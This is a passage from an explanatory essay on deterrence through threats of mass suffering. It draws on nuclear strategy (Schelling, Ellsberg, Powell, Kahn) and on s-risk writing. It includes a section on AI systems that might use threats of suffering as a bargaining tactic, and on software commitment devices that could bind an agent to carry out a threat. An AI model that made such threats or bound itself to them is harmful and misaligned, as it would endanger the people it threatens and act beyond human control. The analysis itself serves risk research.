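# Deterrence by threats of mass suffering: credibility, verification and stability between technologically advanced actors

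## What it means to deter by threatening mass suffering

Deterrence means preventing someone from acting by threatening consequences they want to avoid. In its best-known form, nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it expects ruinous retaliation. A threat of suffering can deter in the same way. Suppose two powerful states dispute a strait. One of them, the threatener, announces that it will inflict severe and lasting suffering on a very large population if the other, the target, sends in its fleet. The target cares about this population, which could be its own citizens, people elsewhere, animals, or digital minds (minds running on computers, which could suffer according to some theories of consciousness). The threatener makes the threat to keep the fleet in port, not because it values the suffering itself.

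In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that hurting people is useful to a threatener only because others will change their behavior to avoid it. The target must therefore see the harm coming and be able to escape it by complying. The two sides must also have some interests in common. If the threatener valued the suffering more than compliance, it would inflict the harm instead of bargaining. A threat that works may cause little visible harm. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, although the threat of violence made the Danes submit.

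### What the threatener asks for, and how it threatens

"Stay out of the strait" is a deterrent demand. If the fleet is already there and the threatener wants it to leave, the threat is what Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, called compellence, which means threatening harm to force a change of conduct. A deterrer makes the threat and waits, leaving the first move to the target. A compeller has to set a deadline and say how far the target must withdraw. Often it must also start the harm and continue until the target gives way, because nothing else would convince the target that it means to go on.

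The contrast between deterrence and compellence matters a good deal when the threatened harm is enormous. A trip-wire can be set to cause harm far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works, it never goes off. Someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless another person moves is in a worse position, because nobody quite believes the threat until the bomb is thrown. By that reasoning, threats of mass suffering should suit deterrence better than compellence, though Schelling drew the contrast from conventional and nuclear cases.

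The threatener in the strait could instead have laid mines and told the target that its ships would not get through. That would be denial, which threatens to make the action fail. The threat against the population is punishment, which threatens to hurt the target but would not stop its ships. Denial is a contest of strength, in which one side's strength offsets the other's. Schelling observed that the power to hurt is not offset in this way, since two states can hurt each other terribly even though they cannot both overpower each other. A state too weak to close the strait might therefore still be able to punish. Schelling thought hostages were the purest case of this power, and the population in the example is a hostage population, even if it lives nowhere near either state.

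### When the target complies

Write b for what the target gains by defying the threat and H for the harm threatened, in the same units. Write p for the probability the target gives to the threatener's carrying out the threat if defied. That probability is the threat's credibility. Defiance is worth b − pH to the target on average, and compliance is worth nothing either way, so the target complies when

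p × H > b, or equivalently p > b/H.

With b = 10 and H = 100, the target complies once p passes 0.1. With H = 10,000 it complies once p passes 0.001, one chance in a thousand. (Whether p would hold up while H grows a hundredfold is another matter.)

H stands for how much the target would mind the threatened suffering, which may differ from how much anyone would suffer. A government that gives no weight to digital minds has an H of zero for any threat against them, however many there are. The burden on the threatener of carrying out the threat enters the rule only through p, but it affects p a lot. Once the fleet has sailed, inflicting the suffering would take effort, invite retaliation and win back nothing, and a target that can work this out will suspect a bluff. One remedy is a commitment device, which binds an actor to a later action it would otherwise not take. An old military example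 is an army burning the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat.

There is a second belief to manage. Schelling insisted that every threat needs a matching assurance: "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A small extension of the rule makes room for this. Let q be the probability the target gives to suffering the harm even if it complies. Compliance is then worth −qH, and the target complies only when

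(p − q) × H > b.

Take b = 10 and H = 100 again, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.25. The target thinks the threat is fairly credible, but complying reduces its expected harm by only 5, which is less than b, so it still sends the fleet. If q equals p, no harm is large enough to deter. A threatener's reputation for cruelty may raise both p and q.

### Whether the standoff holds

So far only one side has made threats. Suppose the target can threaten back, and each state could wreck the other's means of carrying out its threat by striking first. In a tense week over the strait, each has a reason to strike early simply because the other does. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, bases his definitions of stability on this fear, which he traces to Schelling. He calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first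 out of fear that the other is about to. He defines arms-race stability as the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve one's forces out of worry about who would gain by going first in a crisis.

Acton treats the pressure to strike first and the pressure to build up arms as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that feels vulnerable can fire within minutes or spend years building weapons. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and fear of such a strike was part of why he decided to send missiles to Cuba. In the strait, the slower response would be for the target to spend a decade hiding and duplicating its means of retaliation, while the threatener mistakes this work for preparations to attack. The standard nuclear answer to both problems is mutual assured destruction, in which each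 side could still ruin the other after absorbing a first strike.

These definitions are deliberately narrow. Two states can have perfect crisis stability and still go to war over the strait itself. Usage outside Acton's chapter is loose. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives the common two-part definition of "strategic stability", in which states have no incentive to strike first in a crisis and none to expand their nuclear arms. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's ideas, finds that no clear definition ever took hold.

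The essay also shows a conflict that applies directly to threats of suffering. A threatener gains leverage by seeming dangerous, but crisis stability depends on each side's confidence that the other will not attack. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan for using nuclear weapons as signals, to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk. At about the same time, he was co-writing a book on how arms control could reduce such risks.

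### Threats as a source of deliberate suffering

The nuclear strategists had hundreds of millions of deaths in view. A smaller and newer group of writers worries about even larger harms, called s-risks, short for suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond all that exists now, which excludes even animal farming, with some 70 billion land animals killed each year. A threat against the whole population of a large country would therefore be a threat of mass suffering but not an s-risk, though the same rule for compliance applies to both.

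Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- Incidental s-risks are side effects. Someone pursues profit or knowledge, and the cheapest way to get it happens to hurt enormous numbers of beings, for instance minds inside detailed simulations.
- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals might be suffering on many planets.
- Agential s-risks are deliberate: an agent causes the suffering on purpose.

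Sadism, hatred and the wish for revenge can all produce deliberate suffering, but few agents want suffering for its own sake. Threats matter because they can give other agents a reason to cause it too. Most goals an AI system might have would leave it indifferent to suffering, with no reason to cause it instead of pursuing its goal. That changes in a dispute with someone who does care, because the best thing to threaten is whatever the other side most dreads, and for a compassionate adversary that may well be suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that AI systems that fail to reach a compromise could therefore create suffering as a tactic, even if none of them wants to cause harm.

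But carrying out a threat leaves both parties worse off than a settlement would have, and clever agents should foresee this. In a 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists five reasons they might end up in conflict anyway, which apply to the strait roughly as follows. The target may misjudge the threatener's resolve and take a sincere threat for a bluff. The two may find a fair division of the strait but be unable to trust each other to keep to it. A faulty sensor may wrongly indicate that the fleet has sailed. The threatener may have committed itself to punish at the same time as the target committed itself never to yield. Or one of them may have no wish to settle, or may want to hurt the other. Only this last reason would be a failure of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The other four could lead to conflict even between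 systems that serve their principals faithfully.

On this basis the Center counts several agential s-risks among the largest s-risks, after weighting each by its probability. That is a judgment by a few specialists, and the overview concedes that some very capable people think intelligent systems would avoid such conflicts. Baumann, more cautiously, mentions threats of worst-case outcomes as conceivable in an escalating war, and calls all his examples informed guesses that may cover only a small fraction of the real risk. The Center's own guide also acknowledges general grounds for thinking s-risks very improbable: nobody has direct evidence of one, and most agents have better uses for their resources. On this argument, an agent indifferent to suffering could still acquire a motive for causing it, but nobody knows how often that motive would lead to actual suffering.

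### Who threatens whom

Either of the two states in the strait could instead be an AI system. A state has leaders who answer to somebody and a population that can be held hostage. An AI system may act for a principal, meaning the person, company or government that deployed it. A threatener would coerce such a system by threatening what its principal values, and the principal may or may not intervene in time. A state that delegates its threats to AI systems is a principal in this sense. An AI system may also act for itself, pursuing goals that no human chose for it.

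As Schelling put it, a coercer needs to know what its adversary treasures. If an AI system doesn't care about suffering, threats of suffering can't deter it, but it could still use such threats against people who do care.

Advanced technology makes the possible harm larger than in the case in the strait, above all if digital minds can suffer, since they could far outnumber any population now alive. Events may also move faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that delegating to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict, and that AI in military command could cause rapid escalation nobody intended. It adds that the same systems might mediate disputes or monitor agreements, so it is unclear whether they would make conflict worse or better.

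The remaining change is in how firmly actors can commit themselves. Human leaders make treaties and public promises, which they can usually get out of. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes software commitment devices for AI agents, such as smart contracts, which are programs that execute the terms of an agreement automatically. The intended uses are benign, such as letting developers promise to hold back from risky systems as long as their rivals do too, and the paper predicts a market for these devices because they make deals easier. But the same devices can also bind an agent to a threat, which a program could carry out without the hesitation a president might feel once the fleet had sailed.

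### How much anyone knows

There is very little direct literature on such threats. Much of it comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk and from Baumann, who draw on each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. In its overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported very little technical work outside the organization on preventing the kinds of misalignment that lead to large amounts of suffering. General surveys of AI risk cover the subject only briefly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, covers s-risks in a note marked optional. More researchers would not solve the problem, which Baumann points out, that these scenarios have no comparable precedent and offer no feedback for correcting a mistaken forecast.

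Most of the evidence therefore has to come from related subjects. Game theory can show exactly when a threat would be believed under given assumptions about the players, but not whether real players fit those assumptions. Historical cases involve leaders with everything at stake. However, the threats they faced were of bombing and nuclear war, and successes are hard to count because an adversary that didn't attack may never have intended to. Survey experiments can isolate what makes people condemn a catastrophic threat or give in to one, but respondents lose nothing by answering boldly. In simulated crises, researchers can run AI models through the same confrontation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. These simulations come closest to the actors in question, though a model may behave differently when the stakes are real, and later models may differ from the one tested.

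## Nuclear deterrence theory: when threats are believed and when the balance holds

The threatener in the strait has little reason to carry out its threat once the fleet has sailed. American nuclear strategists of the 1950s faced a harsher version of this problem, because they foresaw mutual assured destruction, under which carrying out a nuclear threat would amount to suicide. They and later game theorists proposed several ways around the problem. All of this work concerns nuclear war and applies to threats of suffering only by analogy.

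### Why the bare threat fails

In a simplified, two-step version of the dispute, the threatener relies on nuclear weapons. The target first chooses whether to keep its fleet in port or send it. If the fleet sails, the threatener either lets it through or launches a nuclear strike. If the threatener strikes, the target hits back with whatever survives.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
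| The fleet stays in port | 0 | 0 |
| The fleet sails and the threatener lets it through | +10 | −10 |
| The fleet sails and the threatener strikes | −100 | −100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last decision first. Once the fleet is at sea, the threatener would lose 10 by doing nothing and 100 by striking, so it does nothing. The target can work this out too, so it compares 10 with 0 and sends the fleet. In the compliance rule, p is zero, and no H is large enough to make up for that. Making the war ten times as destructive for both sides would give the threatener more reason not to strike.

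The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he had given in 1959, laid out a game of the same shape, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He thought most threats had a built-in implausibility, because punishing is costly. A threatener could overcome it by binding itself irrevocably, or by putting up a forfeit that it would lose if it failed to punish. It could also leave the victim unsure what the rational choice would be, or appear irrational. (Hitler, he noted, managed this by being irrational.)

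The backward argument is also fragile because it needs the target to be nearly certain that the threatener will choose sensibly. With the numbers in the table, the target stays in port if it sees even a one-in-ten chance of a strike. A little doubt about the threatener's self-control can therefore deter the target, and most of the later theory is about where such doubt could come from.

### Removing the choice

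A commitment device can remove the option of not punishing. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev models a crisis in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. In the equilibrium he considers most realistic, each side escalates one time in five, so both escalate 4 percent of the time, and each side loses 0.2 on average. If one side visibly destroys its own means of backing down before the crisis begins, the other will lose 1 by yielding or 5 by escalating. It therefore yields, and the side that committed itself gains 1.

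This works only if the opponent can see the commitment and knows that nobody can undo it. American troops in Western Europe were such a commitment. They were too few to stop the Soviet army, but an invader would have had to kill many of them, and no American president could easily have ignored that. Other commitments are harder to believe. Slantchev points out that a leader used to dictatorship may not accept that Congress constrains a president. An opponent can also advance in steps too small to trigger the response, sending first military advisers, then tanks to train the locals, then a division to keep order.

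In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of commitment called a doomsday machine. A computer connected to sensors across the country would set off devices able to kill everyone on Earth if it detected a given number of nuclear explosions on home soil. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did very well on most of these criteria, but he rejected it because it was not controllable. Even if it was very good at preventing war, one failure would kill far too many people, and nobody could step in to stop it.

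The case for automation is that a human who can step in can also back down, which brings back the problem the machine was meant to solve. But Slantchev notes that any warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite, and full automation turns that mistake into a catastrophe. American planners chose the opposite error for their airborne bombers. In a crisis the planes flew to holding points outside Soviet territory, and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. (The Soviet Union later came closer to Kahn's machine with a system called Perimeter.)

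Ellsberg came to believe that the United States and Russia had each built a doomsday machine without meaning to. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he argued that launching either country's arsenal would cause a nuclear winter that killed almost everyone, including most people in the attacking country within a year, and that retaliation would only speed this up slightly. If he was right, the climate effects alone would deter an attacker who understood them. However, the severity of nuclear winter is disputed, and the prospect of it can deter only leaders who believe in it.

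### Leaving something to chance

A threatener can also be dangerous without giving up its freedom to choose, if it can start something that it may not be able to stop. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), called this the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener puts forces on alert or begins a small war without saying that it will start a nuclear one, and everyone knows that a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread maneuver could then start a nuclear war.

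A threat to create a one-in-twenty risk of war remains credible even after a target defies it and suffers nothing. The target has learned very little about whether the risk was real, much as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. If the threat had been a firm promise of war, the same outcome would have exposed it as a bluff. The threatener also has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding a war it never wanted.

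The risk has to be real. Schelling gave the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it, but will take the danger more seriously if the first starts rocking the boat. Similarly, a government can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can keep matters under control.

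A risk used for compellence must also be small. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner can't switch it off until the adversary complies. The danger begins as soon as the box is running, so a large daily chance of war could kill both sides before the adversary had time to give in. A threat of this kind can therefore fail by being too big, which an ordinary deterrent threat never does. Schelling's example of a tolerable rate was 1 percent a week, which adds up to about 10 percent over ten weeks and 41 percent over a year.

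On this view, limited wars serve to raise the risk of general war as well as to win ground. Schelling described the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip-wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of general war rising as an invader moved from one to the next. In August 2026, an essay in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, recommended this idea as a way to deter China from attacking Taiwan.

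A threatener may gain very little, depending on the case, by threatening a risk of war instead of certain war. In one of Slantchev's examples, a defender doesn't know whether its challenger is tough, meaning willing to attack whatever the risk. Threatening certain war is worthwhile if the defender puts the chance of a tough challenger below 80 percent. Threatening only a risk of war raises that limit to just 83 percent, because the risk must be at least 80 percent to deter even a weak challenger.

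A deeper objection is that somebody still has to give the order. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling and his successors treated escalation as if it ran by itself. A spy plane may stray over a border by accident, but a leader decides how to respond. An earlier critic, the game theorist Robert Powell, had concluded that, accidents aside, nothing is left to chance if neither side would ever rationally choose nuclear war.

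Pauly and McDermott reply on Schelling's behalf that the element of chance comes from the leaders themselves. A frightened or humiliated leader may do something he would have rejected the day before, and neither he nor his opponent can predict it. They name three sources of risk: accidents that provoke an overreaction, the limits of a leader's self-control, and subordinates or allies whom nobody fully controls. Their argument rescues the theory but makes it less precise, because nobody can set the risk that a leader will lose self-control at a chosen level, such as 1 percent a week.

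### Who gives way at the brink

Brinkmanship, or coercion by this kind of shared risk, explains how one side can coerce another even when each could destroy the other. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 30 to A and 10 to B. Losing counts as 0, and disaster leaves either side 100 worse off than winning would have. If a side could be sure of winning unless disaster came first, running a risk r of disaster would be worth 30 − 100r to A and 10 − 100r to B. A would therefore accept a risk of up to 30 percent, and B up to 10 percent.

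Ellsberg called a threshold of this kind a critical risk. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls it a state's resolve and gives a general formula. Let w be the value of winning, c the cost of backing down and d the cost of disaster, with the last two measured from the position before the crisis. Then

resolve = (w + c) / (w + d).

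A state will run more risk if it has more to win or more to lose by yielding, and less if the disaster would be worse. The results change a little if disaster is set 100 below losing instead of 100 below winning. With d = 100 and c = 0, the formula then gives A a resolve of 23 percent and B 9 percent, so A is still more resolute.

If both sides know these numbers, B gives way at the start and there is no crisis. B can see that A would outlast it, so holding on would expose B to danger for no gain. Powell shows that B does not need to know A's exact resolve, only that it is higher than B's own.

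Suppose B doesn't know how resolute A is. It thinks A is equally likely to be weak, quitting when the total risk reaches 5 percent, or strong, holding out to 30 percent. B considers staying in until the risk has just passed 5 percent. Against a weak A it wins, and its average gain is 10 − 5 = 5. Against a strong A it runs a 5 percent risk of an outcome worth −90 and then backs down anyway, an average loss of 4.5. Because B thinks the two cases are equally likely, it values the gamble at slightly more than zero and enters the crisis. If A is strong, both sides have faced a 5 percent chance of disaster over a dispute that B would have conceded had it known. If B had put the chance of a weak A at 45 percent instead of 50, it would have stayed out.

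A's behavior is fixed in this simple example, but in Powell's full model each side decides how long to hold on based on what it believes about the other. He compares the crisis to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides face the risk set by the lower bid, because they share the danger until one of them quits. States in this model bid cautiously. When each thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, a state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. The danger is lowest when one side is clearly more resolute, and rises as the balance of resolve becomes harder to judge.

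In an earlier model, Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the most resolute state may not prevail, that greater resolve can make a state less likely to win, and that reducing misperception can destabilize a crisis. Slantchev describes one way this could happen. Only a very determined challenger would escalate against a defender with a reputation for firmness, so a defender that is challenged infers that it faces such an opponent and becomes more willing to give in. A weak challenger that foresees this has a new reason to bluff.

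Some historians and political scientists have doubted that leaders practice brinkmanship. Richard Betts described it as a strategy of maximizing risk, and Marc Trachtenberg thought it required leaders eager to outbid each other. Neither found such behavior in the historical record. Powell replies that the theory does not require eagerness, since a leader can hate every step toward the brink and still take it because backing down seems worse. He reads Trachtenberg's own account of the Cuban missile crisis as an example of this.

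Powell took more seriously another criticism, that the balance of military power hardly matters in the standard models. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he let a challenger choose how much force to use. In this model, using more force raises both the challenger's chance of winning and the risk of nuclear war. He found that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

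### When the threatener would rather retaliate

All these solutions accept that deliberate retaliation is irrational and look for a way around that problem. In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour object to the premise. They argue that classical deterrence theory is inconsistent because it assumes leaders are rational until they are defied, then requires them to act irrationally. In their theory, a threat is credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out once defied.

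Suppose that in the opening game the threatener can answer the fleet with a blockade instead of a nuclear strike. It would lose 8 by blockading and 10 by letting the fleet through, so it would respond, and the target has to take the blockade seriously. If the target doesn't know whether the threatener prefers carrying out its threat to backing down, p is the probability that it does. On this account, a more destructive threat may be a worse one, because p falls if the threatener would suffer more by carrying it out. Zagare and Kilgour therefore see little value in very large arsenals. They also give weight to how satisfied each side is with the status quo, since a target with little to gain from defiance hardly needs deterring.

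Their theory is weakest on the case that troubled the strategists most. Hardly any government would prefer an all-out nuclear war to losing a dispute, so by their reasoning the threat of one should deter nobody, yet the superpowers never fought each other. They can reply that the superpowers may have been fairly content with what they held, or may have feared smaller responses that each would have been willing to carry out. The absence of a war doesn't show which explanation is right. A leader whose country has just been attacked might also want revenge for its own sake, and would then prefer to retaliate even if it achieved nothing.

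### When fear of attack causes an attack

A threat can be perfectly believable and still leave two states close to war, if each worries that the other will strike first. Count the cost of continued peace as 0. Let s be the cost to a state of suffering the first strike and f the cost of striking first, including whatever retaliation follows. If the state puts the probability of an enemy attack at a, waiting costs it a × s on average and striking costs it f. It strikes when

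a × s > f, or equivalently a > f/s.

If s = 100 and the enemy could still retaliate heavily after a first strike, so that f = 80, the state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 percent likely. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, so that f = 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A radar fault that raises the estimate to 30 percent would then lead the state to launch in the second case but not in the first.

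The rule is a simplified version of one in Ellsberg's (1960) *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. There f/s is also a critical risk, but here it is the probability of enemy attack at which a state is indifferent between waiting and striking. Ellsberg stressed that nuclear weapons on both sides don't guarantee deterrence, because even a state that much prefers peace to a successful first strike will attack if it becomes sure enough that its enemy is about to strike first.

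Schelling wanted to know whether fear could reinforce itself until it passed such a threshold. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps out of the same fear. To test the idea, Schelling gave each player a known probability of attacking for no good reason. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack −0.5.

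With those payoffs the threshold is one half. If both players have a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, neither attacks on purpose, and their fear of each other adds nothing to the danger. If one of them has an 80 percent chance, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first, expecting this, attacks as well. Each player's worry about the other's fear makes no difference unless the original danger is enough to make one of them attack, so there is no gradual spiral between these two results.

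A state can therefore benefit from being unable to surprise its enemy. Schelling compares two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. In the same way, a state might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.

These models assume more knowledge and calculation than is realistic. Governments don't know how likely the other side is to attack irrationally, and officers under pressure don't calculate ratios. Ellsberg conceded that Soviet behavior might be impulsive, badly coordinated or the work of disobedient subordinates. He proposed making the advantage of waiting over striking as large as possible, so that bad estimates and hasty decisions would be less likely to make striking look better. He called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and did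 not expect it to provide answers.

### Protecting the weapons and exposing the people

The practical advice is therefore to keep f high for both sides. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, keeps f high directly, since an attacker who can't destroy the enemy's weapons will suffer badly for trying. A state that knows its forces will survive can also wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

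Schelling drew several conclusions that sounded strange to advocates of disarmament. He argued that 200 bombers safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. He thought missile submarines were reassuring, and that a navy trying hard to find ways to detect them should hope to fail. He also thought a state shouldn't want to be the only one with invulnerable submarines, because an enemy worried about its own forces is dangerous.

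Larger arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state has 200, an attacker needs a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. When both sides have many missiles, neither can gain a decisive lead by hiding a few more. Schelling didn't think this was a strong argument for an arms race, but it showed that having fewer weapons isn't necessarily safer.

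Damage limitation means reducing the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war, for instance by building shelters, intercepting missiles or destroying them before launch. It can lower f, the harm the state suffers if it strikes first, more than s, the harm it suffers if it strikes second, because shelters and interceptors work better against a damaged enemy's retaliation than against a full attack. If f falls from 80 to 20 while s stays near 100, the state needs far less provocation to strike. Its enemy can see this and has reason to think an attack more likely.

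Ellsberg analysed a similar case, a plan to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them without warning, so they would add little to American retaliation and would be useful mainly if the United States fired first. They would make an American first strike more damaging to the Soviet Union and more advantageous to the United States. This would lower both states' thresholds for striking first and make war more likely, although the missiles were meant to strengthen deterrence.

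Missile defense also raises the danger by increasing a state's resolve. In Powell's formula, a state with 10 at stake and 100 to lose has a resolve of about 9 percent. If a defense system cuts the expected loss to 50, its resolve rises to about 17 percent, and it will press harder in a crisis. Powell concludes that an American missile defense would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States unless it worked extremely well. Leaders could rationally choose to run more risk even if they judged the system correctly.

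There is a serious case for shelters, because deterrence may fail whatever anyone does, and shelters would then save lives. Kahn also argued that a state able to strike first with bearable losses could deter lesser provocations that a threat of mutual suicide would not. Ellsberg rejected that policy but accepted that limiting the damage if deterrence fails is a legitimate aim. He also accepted that this aim may conflict with making failure less likely, and nobody has found a way to maximise both.

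### Cities as hostages

The theory thus recommends protecting missiles and leaving the population vulnerable. Schelling recognized that this resembled the old practice of exchanging hostages, which rulers who didn't trust each other used as security for a promise. Nuclear weapons let each government hold the other's entire population hostage without moving anyone. He called a weapon that can only hurt people, and can't damage the enemy's missiles, "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first.

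This is the nuclear form of a threat of mass suffering. It is punishment with no element of denial, aimed at people who have no say in the dispute. Schelling argued that, by this reasoning, a government that wants each surviving bomb to be as frightening as possible should welcome inventions that make its retaliatory weapons deadlier to civilians. He quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie on a possible need for "super-dirty bombs".

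Many people find the arrangement monstrous. It also has the original problem, because killing the hostages after an attack undoes none of the damage. Schelling defended it by arguing that no court can enforce a bargain between nuclear powers. If enemies have no other security to offer each other, hostages may be their only way to reach a bargain.

A threatener could also harm the hostages a few at a time. Strategists have discussed destroying a single city and threatening the next unless the enemy retreats. Slantchev explains that a country with most of its cities intact still has a great deal to protect, and so has a reason to stop fighting that a country that has lost everything lacks. Limited attacks make the threat more credible because each step is less suicidal than an all-out attack, but they also make the first step easier to take. Powell (1989) modeled the strategy in *Nuclear Deterrence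 and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* and found that states prefer smaller and less destructive options, and that having them may make a nuclear exchange more likely.

### Stability above and fighting below

If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel free to fight smaller wars. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox and usually credit it to Glenn Snyder, who described it in 1965. In the strait, a target that is sure the threatener will never use its worst weapon can send the fleet, or a few patrol boats, without fearing that weapon.

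Schelling's account of limited war implies the opposite. If any fight between nuclear powers might get out of hand, fear of a large war deters small ones too. The stability-instability paradox depends on small wars staying small, while brinkmanship depends on the risk that they won't, so the two can't both hold at full strength.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the political scientist Peter Schram models what happens when a conventional war can accidentally turn nuclear. A defender chooses how strongly to arm, and a challenger then decides whether to try to seize something of value. If the challenger tries, the defender either gives it up or fights with conventional forces. The fight ends in a conventional victory for one side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Longer wars bring more opportunities for an accident, and wars between equals last longest. If, for illustration,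 a conventional ending is forty times as likely as a nuclear one on any given day of an even contest, the overall chance of a nuclear exchange is about 2.4 percent. If the defender is strong enough to have a 90 percent chance of winning, the war ends sooner and the chance drops to about 0.9 percent.

The risk of accident makes fighting worse for both sides, and Schram finds that this can help or hurt the defender. If the challenger was sure that the defender would fight, the added danger makes a challenge less attractive, and the defender can manage with fewer troops. But if the challenger doubted that the defender would fight, the added danger makes the defender more tempted to give in, so the defender has to arm more heavily to stay credible. Greater nuclear danger can therefore make deterrence fail more often. Schram sees this as one reason President Eisenhower's administration had trouble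 replacing expensive armies with nuclear threats.

The model also gives states a reason to fight quickly. Schram contrasts the restraint of the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan with the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. He thinks the Soviets used so much force partly because a long struggle would have been more dangerous. Both cases fit the model, but other explanations fit them too. The result also depends on his assumption that longer wars are riskier. He acknowledges that a massive opening attack, or hurried decisions, might carry more nuclear risk than a slow campaign. If so, a state that struck hard to end a war quickly would increase the risk it was trying to reduce.

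## How the theory changes when the threatened harm is suffering

Nuclear strategists assumed that each side wanted its own people to live and that an all-out exchange would end quickly. Both assumptions may fail when the threatened harm is suffering. The victims may belong to neither side, one side may not care about them at all, and the harm may last as long as someone keeps inflicting it.

All the work on these differences is theoretical. Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses threats of suffering directly. The debate about whether a humane government could make such a threat comes from philosophers' arguments about nuclear retaliation.

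### Why a bigger threat can do more harm

In the compliance rule, p × H > b, a larger harm (H) can make up for lower credibility (p). Nuclear war puts a rough ceiling on H, because it can't kill more people than there are. Suffering has no obvious ceiling, because it can last longer or involve more victims, although H may grow more slowly than the suffering does, since people tend to respond weakly to the number of victims. Even if the largest threat deters almost every target, it is not the safest if a few defy it anyway.

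The following illustration uses invented numbers and comes from no published model. A threatener faces many targets, one at a time, and is certain to punish any that defy it, so p = 1. The targets' gains from defiance follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, which means that small gains are common and very large ones are rare. The share of targets with a gain above H is e^(−H/10). In addition, 1 percent of targets defy whatever the threat. The expected harm per target is then

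H × (0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−H/10)).

| Harm threatened (H) | Targets that defy | Expected harm per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 63 | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |

As H rises from 10 to about 63, the expected harm falls because many more targets comply. Beyond that point, almost every target that will ever comply already does, so a larger threat mainly increases the harm that follows when one of the stubborn 1 percent defies it. Raising H from 100 to 10,000 makes about one more target in 22,000 comply and multiplies the expected harm by 100.

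Expected harm eventually rises with H because 1 percent of targets defy every threat, whatever its size. Without such targets, it would keep falling toward zero as H grew. If they were one in a million, a threat of 10,000 would produce an expected harm of only 0.01. At high H, larger threats therefore increase expected harm unless unconditional defiance becomes rarer at least as fast as the threats grow. There is little reason to expect that, because causes of such defiance like a faulty sensor or an earlier vow never to yield do not depend on H. The exponential distribution matters less to the result. If very large gains from defiance were more common, expected harm would fall more slowly and reach its lowest point at a higher H. The calculation also leaves out any harm that the threats prevent by making targets behave better.

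Competition between threateners could make defiance more common. Baumann imagines several extortionists threatening the same target, each outbidding the last. The target can't give in to all of them, so at least one is likely to carry out its threat. He doubts that such bidding would work well, because a target with many potential extortionists has more reason to adopt a policy of never giving in.

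### Why compassion exposes an actor

H depends on how much the target cares about the victims. If V is the victims' suffering and w is the weight the target gives it, from 0 (complete indifference) to 1 (full concern), then H = w × V.

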